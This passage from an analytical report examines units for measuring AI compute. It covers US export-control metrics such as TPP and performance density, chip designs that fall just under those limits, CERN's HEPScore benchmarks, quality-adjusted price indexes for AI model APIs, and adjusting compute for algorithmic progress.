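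The US government repeatedly raised the limits. In March 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) allowed computers of up to 33,000 MTOPS to go to a group of countries called Computer Tier 2 without an individual license. In October, the bureau raised that limit to 45,000 and set one of 28,000 for the more restricted Tier 3. Both times it cited continuing technological advancement in the computer industry. By 2002 the licensing threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

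Some computers that needed an export license in March 2000 no longer needed one in October, although they were just as useful to a weapons designer. The limits rose as the computers on sale became faster, much as the EU's threshold for AI models would rise as models improved if it were meant to single out the most advanced ones.

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted the new formula in April 2006, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). (The bureau, or BIS, is the former Bureau of Export Administration.) The result is in weighted teraflops:

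APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Speed here means trillions of operations a second, counting only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, were typical of specially ordered supercomputers in 2006, while ordinary servers lacked them. At 1 trillion operations a second, a vector machine scored 0.9 and a cluster of ordinary servers scored 0.3. The first limit was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a license.

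That was the intention. GAO reports that the president told Congress that APP better separated high-end, special-order computers from systems anyone could buy, and that it was more accurate and easier to calculate than MTOPS. The weights may partly reflect vector machines' tendency to run closer to their rated speed, but they also reflect a policy choice about which buyers to check. The limit then rose, as the CTP limits had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it again, to 12.5.

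### Total Processing Performance

APP is nearly useless for AI chips because developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip without any 64-bit circuits would score zero, however fast it trained a model. When the United States began to restrict AI chips in October 2022, it therefore multiplied operations per second by bit length. Since 2023 the official name of this unit has been Total Processing Performance (TPP). GOMSA (2026), which reproduces a US tariff note, gives the definition:

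TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the total differs by bit length, reports the highest.

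Nvidia's H200 chip matters for current US policy toward China. Its data sheet lists a speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without the mode that skips zeros.

1. Halve the figure to get multiply-accumulate steps, which gives 494.5 MacTOPS.
2. Multiply by 2 and by 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,824.
3. Check the 8-bit figure. The chip performs about 1,979 trillion of these operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, practically the same.

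TPP thus accounts for the problem, noted by Heim and Koessler, that operations on long and short numbers are not the same. But the three export units treat this problem very differently. The table shows how much one operation counts in each unit, with values for CTP and TPP scaled so that a 64-bit operation counts as 1.

| Unit | 64-bit operation | 16-bit operation | 8-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
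| CTP | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| APP | 0.3 or 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The TPP weights do not come from a regression or a test of AI training. They are simple and hard to dispute, but they would be wrong for a developer who had learned to train equally good models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. That developer's H200s would do twice as much useful work, but the chips' TPP would not change.

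### Chips that stay just under the limit

The 2022 rule applied to chips with a score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no license. Nvidia later slowed data exchange on the much faster H100 in the same way and sold that version in China as the H800.

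A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on data exchange. The obvious next move for a vendor would have been to sell smaller chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to link together. The new rule therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

Suppose a chip of 800 square millimeters has a TPP of 6,400, so its density is 8. (These numbers are invented.) If the vendor divides the design into four chips of 200 square millimeters, each has a TPP of 1,600, well under the old limit, but the density of each is still 8. The 2023 limits for data-center chips catch them:

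| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| License | 4,800 or more | any |
| License | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS before export | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS before export | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Dividing the design into five chips would still work, because each would have a TPP of 1,280. But the buyer would then have to connect many small chips, which adds expense and reduces speed.

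Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 814 square millimeters. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density is 2.9, just below 3.2. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reported that Nvidia kept raising its production targets for the H20 and a similar chip, the B20, although it earned less on them than on the H200 and B200.

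An H20 has 15 percent of the TPP of an H100. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, about a fifth faster than the H100. When a trained model writes text for a few users at a time, the chip spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, so for this work the H20 can match or beat the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license after all, because of how fast it moved data to and from memory and other chips.

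### The AI Diffusion rule's country allocations

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the closest thing yet to an international compute quota. Harithas (2025) called it perhaps the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Each country in between, which meant most of the world, received an allocation measured in total processing performance (TPP).

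The allocation was 790 million TPP. At 15,824 TPP per chip, that is about 49,900 H100s or H200s, in line with the figure of around 50,000 in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the allocation as a single cumulative maximum for 2025 through 2027, which could double for a country whose government committed to protecting the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no allocation for later years because, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

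Because the allocation was in TPP, it automatically covered fewer chips as they became more powerful. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 36,000, so the same allocation covered only about 21,900 B200s. A cap of 50,000 chips would have let a country more than double its computing power by choosing the newer model.

The allocation made no adjustment for algorithms. If capability per operation had tripled by the end of 2027, as in the invented example at the start, 790 million TPP would have equaled 2.37 billion in base-year terms. The allocation also limited speed rather than total operations. Running for a year at their rated speed, the chips it allowed would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 16-bit operations, enough for more than 150 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. For models, the same rule did count total operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes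 Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A country could also hold more than 790 million, because some chips did not count toward that limit. CSIS notes that small orders, of up to roughly 1,700 H100 equivalents, were excluded. So were chips for companies with a special authorization. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company's purchases use up its host country's allocation until the company gets such an authorization, after which it has its own allocation. Identical chips in the same country could therefore be counted differently depending on who bought them.

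No country ever tested these limits, because in May 2025, just before exporters had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

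### Chips for China in 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licenses to export restricted AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers the characteristic that Nvidia had exploited in designing the H20.

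The government set these limits to fit chips that already existed, whereas for the previous three years vendors had adapted their chips to its limits. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 20,912, less than half a percent under the limit. The tariff note in GOMSA is tighter still. It covers chips in two narrow bands of TPP and memory speed, one containing the H200 and the other the MI325X.

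The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy to China* puts the increase over the earlier limit at 13 times. That matches 21,000 divided by 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the 2023 rule could require a license. The increase over the 4,800 limit is 4.4 times. Both figures are correct, but neither compares two products. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, the chip that Nvidia had been selling in China.

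The rule also caps the volume of a product shipped to China and Macau at half of what the vendor has shipped to American customers. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* states the cap in aggregate TPP, which makes no difference for a single product because every unit has the same score. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumed that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. China could then buy up to 850,000, or the equivalent of almost 900,000 with AMD's chips included. That is about 18 times the allocation that the Diffusion rule had offered to friendlier countries. BIS can still refuse any license.

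Unlike the Diffusion rule, this cap limits a ratio. If a better training method doubles what an H200 can do, it does so in both countries, so China's permitted shipments still amount to half of America's. A government that cares only about its lead over a rival can leave the algorithm factor out of its quota, as long as both sides use the same algorithms, but it must include the factor if it wants to keep anyone from training a model above a certain level.

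In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter now needs a license for chips bound for any data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Running at their rated speed for a year, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations. At half that speed, which is more realistic for a training run, a customer just under the limit could still train a model that exceeds the EU's threshold.

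The limit covers the computing a customer gets from a single data center or several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. This prevents a cloud company from dividing a large cluster among several buildings, just as performance density was meant to prevent vendors from dividing a large chip. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which no performance unit could distinguish from computing used to train a chatbot.

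### Benchmark units for the LHC

CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), relies on computing centers in many countries to process the collider's data. The centers belong to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid and pledge capacity in advance. One center may have many old servers and another a few new ones, so their pledges need a common unit, which since 2009 has been a benchmark score.

The first version was HEP-SPEC06 (HEP stands for high-energy physics). *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting of WLCG computing* (2020) describes it as a set of seven general programs from a 2006 suite by SPEC, the organization whose scores appear in the microprocessor indexes. The physicists chose the programs written in C++ and set rules for preparing them. They then ran typical physics software on a varied cluster of test machines, and the machines with higher scores also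 completed more work. The physics software came from all four main LHC experiments and covered the full process from simulating particle collisions to reconstructing them from detector signals.

HEP-SPEC06 runs a separate copy of each program on every core, so it resembles SPEC's rate score more than its speed score. The physicists could choose between the two approaches more easily than the economists who studied Intel's chips, because they knew the grid would run huge numbers of independent jobs.

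In April 2023 the grid released a successor, HEPScore23, which uses the experiments' own software. According to *HEP Benchmark Suite* (2024), it contains seven workloads from five experiments and runs each of them three times. Each workload comes in a container, a package that includes everything the program needs, so it runs the same way at every center. The score combines the seven results:

HEPScore23 = S × (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₇)^(1/7)

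Each r is the machine's speed on one workload divided by that of a reference machine, a server with Intel's Xeon Gold 6326 processor. S is the reference machine's score on the old benchmark. In an invented example, S is 1,000 and a new server runs four of the workloads twice as fast as the reference machine and the other three 1.5 times as fast. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 1.768, so the server scores 1,768.

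Setting S this way makes one new unit equal to one old unit on the reference machine, which links the two series at a single point. On other machines, the two scores can differ. If the server in the example scored 1,600 on HEP-SPEC06, its owner would gain 10 percent by switching. *HEPScore* (2023) plots the ratio of the two scores by the year each server model came out. It also explains that the grid did not require centers to retest their existing machines and asked them to use the new benchmark only for new purchases. No center's pledge therefore shrank immediately, but for some years the total would be a sum of two slightly different units.

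*Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) compares computing centers using HEPScore23 instead of FLOPS, to measure useful capacity. It gives a typical score of 20 to 40 per core and cautions that other benchmarks may be more accurate for other sciences. A score that predicts how fast a server will simulate particle collisions may be a poor guide to how fast it can train a language model.

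HEPScore23 is a benchmark for general-purpose processors and has no score for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. A center that buys GPUs therefore has no HEPScore23 figure for them to count toward its pledge. A fair score would be hard to devise because an experiment must rewrite much of its software before it can use a GPU, so the chip's usefulness depends on whether the experiment has done this.

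Amazon's cloud service once used a much cruder unit of the same kind, the EC2 Compute Unit, roughly equal to the capacity of one 1.0 to 1.2 gigahertz server processor from 2007.

### Rated speed and measured work

An inspector can check a chip's rated speed without knowing anything about its owner's work. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications of every shipment to China, though the laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip. After that, inspectors only need to count the chips. But a rated speed is a maximum that real programs seldom approach. Large training runs often reach less than half of it, and the H20 shows that two chips with very different ratings can do some jobs equally well.

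HEPScore23 comes much closer to measuring useful work, but it depends on the centers' cooperation. The centers run the benchmark on their own machines and want a high score because it helps them meet their pledges. Under a quota, the owner would want a low score and could get one by switching off cores or choosing poor settings. The grid's software already compares results with those from reference machines to find badly configured servers. The same check could expose some of this cheating, but only if the owner let an inspector run the tests. A vendor that wants a lower TPP has to make a chip that is actually slower at arithmetic, which is harder to undo after an inspection than a change of settings.

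A quota could use both kinds of unit. The regulator would run a broad set of AI workloads on each new type of chip, without involving the chips' owners, and publish the result as that chip's weight. After that, it would only need to count chips. The H20's weight would have reflected its fast memory if the workloads had included running models as well as training them.

Such a weight would still cover only hardware. The export units exclude software. HEPScore23 does run software, but comparing each machine with a reference machine cancels out any improvement in that software. Suppose a server simulates 20 collisions a minute and the reference machine 10, a ratio of 2. If physicists then make the program twice as fast, the two machines manage 40 and 20, and the ratio is still 2. This suits the grid, because an experiment with faster software can request fewer units. A regulator who wants to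 measure algorithmic progress has to compare old and new software on the same machine instead.

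## Price indexes for AI services, 2025 to 2026

Companies that build on an AI model usually access it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answer. They pay by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word, and most sellers publish a price per million tokens. Since 2025, several research groups have used these prices to build quality-adjusted indexes. Because buyers pay for the model's output rather than the hardware, the indexes reflect improvements in software as well as chips.

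The estimates of how fast prices fell range from 7 percent to more than 90 percent a year. They cover different periods and sets of models, but much of the disagreement comes from how each index measures quality.

### One capability score from 64 benchmarks

Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute built the most detailed index. For *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most of the price history comes from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand against the source pages and found no errors, though none of the 40 came from the archive.

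Each price is a weighted average that counts the price of input, the text a customer sends, three times as heavily as the price of output. A model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has an average price of (3 × 2 + 10) ÷ 4 = $4 per million tokens. These are list prices, so the index does not reflect any discounts.

Measuring quality is harder because no benchmark covers every model and older benchmarks become too easy. Zhu therefore estimated a capability scale, which gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams:

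logit(benchmark score) = a × (capability − d) + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The term d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zhu fixes a at 1 and d at 0. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73 percent on it, and a model with a capability of 2 should score 88 percent. On a harder benchmark with d at 2, the same models should score 27 and 50 percent.

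Zhu fitted this equation to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks are anchors, which link older and newer models because both have scores on them. Zhu estimates the scale from the anchors first and then places the other benchmarks on it, so a defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

### A 40 percent fall that matched models miss

Zhu uses prices and capability scores for 500 models to run a time-dummy regression over 13 months at a time, with capability as the only measure of quality. Zhu keeps only the price change between the last two months of each window, moves the window forward by a month, repeats the regression and chains the changes. This lets b, the coefficient on capability, vary over time. With the capability scores treated as exact, b fell from 1.24 in the first window to 0.63 in the last. This means that one standard deviation of extra capability was associated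 with a price about 3.5 times as high in the first window and about 1.9 times as high in the last.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 0.07 a year in logs, or 7 percent. The hedonic index fell 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89 in logs. The average posted price of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year, but adjusting for their rising capability subtracted 0.58, so the whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models. Developers released these models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed and rarely changed the old prices, much as Intel did under static pricing.

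Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025. New entrants in February included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-5 nano accounts for 43 percent of the September drop. Starting the index one month later, after the February drop, lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but AI could still have been improving. If a developer releases a better model and charges correspondingly more for it, the constant-quality price stays the same. A regulator who read the flat index as a pause in progress could leave a quota too loose.

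The index also gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one, because Zhu had no sales data covering the whole period. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell 1.94 a year in logs without weights and 3.07 with them. Both declines are much faster than the main estimate, so the result depends on the choice of models as well as the weights.

### Three treatments of measurement error

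The capability scores are themselves estimates, and they are least reliable for models with few benchmark results. Zhu compares three ways of handling this error:

- **Point estimates** treat every score as exact.
- **Plausible values** replace each score with 20 random draws from the range that fits the model's benchmark results. Zhu calculates the index for each draw and combines the results.
- **Regression calibration** moves each score toward the average for models that entered the data in the same month, and moves uncertain scores further.

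Before estimating anything, Zhu chose to use plausible values, and the 0.51 comes from them. These values are drawn without using prices, so a model that gets a high draw by chance has no correspondingly high price. This makes capability appear to matter less for price than it does. In a typical window, it reduces b to 61 percent of its point-estimate value, which makes the index fall more slowly.

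Regression calibration keeps only part of the distance between a model's score and the average for its month:

share kept = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Zhu estimates τ², the variance of true capability around that average, at 0.275, and s is the standard error of the model's score. A model with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps 94 percent of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps 22 percent.

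With all ten anchors, the annual fall is 0.51 with plausible values, 0.75 with regression calibration and 0.89 with point estimates. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

### Dropping six suspect benchmarks

A benchmark score is misleading if the model's training data included the questions and answers. This contamination is also a measurement error, but it is not random, because it mostly raises the scores of models trained after the questions became public. None of the three treatments can remove this kind of error.

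Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether models from different years that the scale rated equally capable got different results on the same anchor benchmark. They did on six of the nine anchors with enough data: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between older and newer models might too.

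Zhu then re-estimated the scale without those six. The ranking of the 496 models in the comparison hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the price index changed a great deal. The table gives the annual fall in the index, in logs, with 95 percent intervals.

| Treatment | All ten anchors | Without the six | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
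| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

The rate can change this much because a price index depends on the distances between models, which a ranking does not determine. In the invented example below, two scales put four models in the same order: A, C, B, D.

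| Model | On sale | Price | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Year 1 | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Year 2 | $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Year 2 | $2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Average capability rises by 0.5 on both scales, while average prices stay the same. On the first scale, the price doubles with each point of capability, so the constant-quality price falls to 2^(−0.5) = 0.71 times its old level, a drop of 29 percent. On the second scale, the price doubles every two points, so the constant-quality price falls to 2^(−0.25) = 0.84 times its old level, a drop of 16 percent.

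Much the same happened in Zhu's data. With point estimates, the average gain in capability rose only slightly when the six anchors were removed, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but the typical value of b fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The stable gain is slightly surprising, because it should have shrunk if newer models had simply memorized the answers. However, each scale has its own standard deviation, which could hide some shrinkage.

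The lower rates are not simply the higher ones corrected for contamination, because three of the four anchors that remain in the reduced scale failed Zhu's preferred contamination test. The test compares models released before and after a benchmark was published, and only those three anchors had enough models on both sides. The fourth, MATH Level 5, had no models released before its publication to compare.

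A capability-adjusted quota would likewise depend on how far apart models are in capability. A regulator who knows only that this year's models outrank last year's cannot tell whether to cut the limit by 5 percent or by half.

### The August data and the withdrawn result

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. August prices came from live websites, while prices for all earlier months came from archived pages. Only nine of July's 295 listings appear under the same source in August. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both months. Yet the two published rates imply that the index fell by about 0.39 in August alone, compared with at most 0.23 in any earlier month.

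Zhu now ends the index in July, having overridden a rule fixed in advance after seeing the August result. The evidence for this decision is strong, but firms with allowances at stake would be suspicious of an agency that chose its end date this way.

Zhu also withdrew the first version's result for the price of a completed task. A price per token can be misleading when newer models use more tokens, as reasoning models do when they write out long intermediate steps. Zhu tried to correct for this by multiplying each price by the number of tokens the model needs. But Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. One of the three resulting indexes falls and two rise, and all of their intervals include zero.

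### Dividing the price by a capability score

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) uses a simpler method. It divides the token price of each of 21 model releases from March 2023 to March 2026 by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organization, builds that index from many benchmarks using item response theory. The adjusted price falls 38.5 percent a year, compared with 24.5 percent for the unadjusted price.

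They argue that hedonic methods suit AI poorly. A hedonic regression needs a stable list of measurable characteristics and works best when products improve gradually on those characteristics. AI often improves in jumps, through new designs or greater scale, and its performance depends on how chips, software and training data work together. They therefore adjust prices for what the whole system can do.

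This is a good argument against a regression on technical features such as the number of parameters. It is much weaker against Zhu's regression, whose only characteristic is measured capability. Division is also a hedonic adjustment of a kind, with the coefficient set at 1 instead of estimated:

ln(price ÷ score) = ln(price) − 1 × ln(score)

Dividing one capability score by another makes sense only if a score of zero means no capability, and the Epoch index has no such zero. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but it could have chosen other numbers. GPT-4 scores 125.8, so GPT-5 appears to be 150 ÷ 125.8 = 1.19 times as capable. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the distances between models unchanged, but the ratio becomes 50 ÷ 25.8 = 1.94. If both models had the same token price, the first ratio would give a quality-adjusted price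 fall of 16 percent and the second a fall of 48 percent.

Temperature has the same problem. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Zhu's regression avoids the problem because it uses only differences in capability, so subtracting 100 from every score would not affect its estimated price changes. Effective compute avoids it too, because a count of operations has a true zero.

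The draft's numbers are also inconsistent. In the draft, the token price falls from $45 to $21, and the price at constant capability falls from $45 to about $8. Adjusting $21 down to $8 would require a model 2.6 times as capable as GPT-4, which means an Epoch score of about 330. At the draft's growth rate of 15 points a year, a leading model in March 2026 would score around 160, which would give a constant-capability price of about $16.50.

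The draft's table of individual models does not explain the $8 either. Its entries for GPT-5 show a model 1.75 times as capable as GPT-4, which would put GPT-4's score at about 86, while its entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a GPT-4 score of about 96. For the last model, released in March 2026, the table gives an adjusted price of about $11 and the trend line gives about $5. The 2026 adjusted price closest to $8 is $8.40, for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a token price of $15. The draft may have combined one model's token price with another's adjusted price.

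It also dates GPT-5 to January 2026, although Zhu's data include GPT-5 mini and nano from September 2025. The 38.5 percent is close to Zhu's 40 percent, but given these problems the agreement is probably a coincidence.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD collects prices from cloud companies' websites and matches them with benchmark results. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by an average of 80 percent in two years. They also find that each month, better or cheaper models replaced about 30 percent of those offering the best combination of price and performance. Zhu dates the 80 percent fall to March 2023 through January 2025, which implies an annual decline of 0.88 in logs, or 59 percent.

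The OECD's methodological note *AIKoD data* explains how the AIKoD database measures quality. For text models, the score is a weighted average of results on four kinds of task, from high-school questions to novel problems, so the weights determine how much gains on easy questions count relative to gains on hard ones. The database also covers models that produce images or audio, with a separate quality measure for each type.

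The ratio that the note uses to adjust prices for reasoning models may be inverted. Providers of these models charge for tokens that the user never sees, and the note multiplies the output price by the ratio of visible output tokens to all output tokens. If a model writes 200 visible tokens and 800 hidden ones, the customer pays for 1,000 tokens to get 200, so the output price should be multiplied by five. The note's formula would multiply it by 0.2, which would make the model look cheaper instead.

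### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate how quickly a given benchmark score gets cheaper. They put the reduction at roughly five to ten times a year. Their regression is

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + b × logit(score) + g × years + error

The cost is the number of tokens a model uses on the benchmark multiplied by the lowest price per token any provider charges. If g is −1.67, the cost of the same score falls by a factor of e^1.67 = 5.3 each year.

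The main sample excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table shows the factor by which the cost of reaching a given score fell each year between April 2024 and November 2025, with 90 percent intervals for the main sample.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 |
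| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 |

The programming estimate is based on 13 observations, and its interval includes a price increase. Rates also vary widely within a single benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring ones. GPQA Diamond is also one of the six anchors that Zhu flagged. If newer, cheaper models score better on it than their general ability warrants, the estimate overstates how fast prices fell.

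Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Matching the previous year's best score became much cheaper, but each new record required a model that was larger or generated more tokens.

### Why the rates differ

| Index | Period | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price of each existing model | 7% |
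| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price at constant capability | 40% (29% to 59% across the six versions) |
| Bontadini and colleagues | March 2023 to March 2026 | Token price divided by Epoch score | 38.5% |
| André and colleagues | March 2023 to January 2025 | Quality-adjusted price of text, image and audio models | 59% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a given score, best-value models | 81% |
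| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a given score, best-value models | 91% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The OECD's period ends just as Zhu's begins, and only Zhu's includes April to July 2026, when prices were flat. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also finds falling token prices, but sorts models into tiers by price, so its rates of decline do not hold quality constant.

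Gundlach and colleagues follow the models with the best value for money, while Zhu averages over the whole market. This difference probably explains less of the gap between their estimates than it seems to. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, the price fell 37 percent a year (0.46 in logs). With the threshold raised to the top quarter, it fell 57 percent a year. Both declines are still well below 81 percent, so most of the remaining gap must come from the different periods, benchmarks and providers.

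Accounting for the number of tokens used has the opposite effect. Newer models often use more tokens, so the cost of running a benchmark falls more slowly than the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as one reason they found slower price declines than an earlier Epoch AI study, which found that the token price of a given performance level fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

For a compute quota, the most efficient way to reach a capability matters more than the market average, because a developer near the limit would look for it. But all of these indexes measure the price of using finished models. Setting a quota on training requires knowing how much computing it takes to make one.

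## Adjusting compute for better algorithms: a unit worked through

A developer who wants to match last year's best AI model usually needs fewer operations than the original developer did. Algorithmic progress is this fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. To measure it, researchers compare models' capability scores with the compute that went into training them. The calculation has the same form as a time-dummy price regression:

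score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + g(t) + error

The score replaces log price, and compute replaces the product's characteristics. The coefficient b is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. The term g(t) is the gain in score at constant compute, just as the time term in a price regression is the price change at constant quality.

A quota needs this gain in operations instead of points. Suppose g has risen by 8 points since the base year and b is 10. A developer in the base year could have gained the same 8 points by using 10^(8/10) = 6.3 times as much compute. In general, the efficiency multiplier is

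A = 10^((g(t) − g(0)) ÷ b)

Multiplying a model's training compute by A gives its effective compute, the amount that the base-year algorithm would have needed to match it.

Because A is a ratio of two amounts of compute, it does not depend on where zero is set on the capability scale. Doubling every score doubles both g and b, so A stays the same. The spacing of the scale still matters, because the regression assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points at every level.

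The slope b has a large effect on the result. If g rises by 8 points a year, A grows as follows (all these numbers are invented):

| Points per tenfold increase in compute (b) | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 6.3 times |
| 6 | 21.5 times |

In practice the uncertainty is greater, because nobody observes g directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year while their training compute quadruples. If b is 10, compute explains 6 of those points and algorithms the other 8, so A grows by a factor of 6.3 a year. If b is 15, compute explains 9 points and algorithms 5, so A grows by a factor of only 2.1. If b is 6, algorithms explain 10.4 points, and A grows by a factor of 54. The result varies this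 much because the slope b is used twice, first to divide the gain between compute and algorithms, and then to convert the algorithms' share into compute.

### Six times a year, from twelve models

A regression on all models whose training compute is known overstates b, because larger models also tend to be newer and better designed. The estimate therefore includes part of the gain from algorithms. The regressions that left out the number of cores similarly inflated the value of processor speed.

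Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by estimating the slope only within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. They first built a capability scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 has 1.60 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all made by Meta. The table converts each family's slope to points per tenfold increase in compute.

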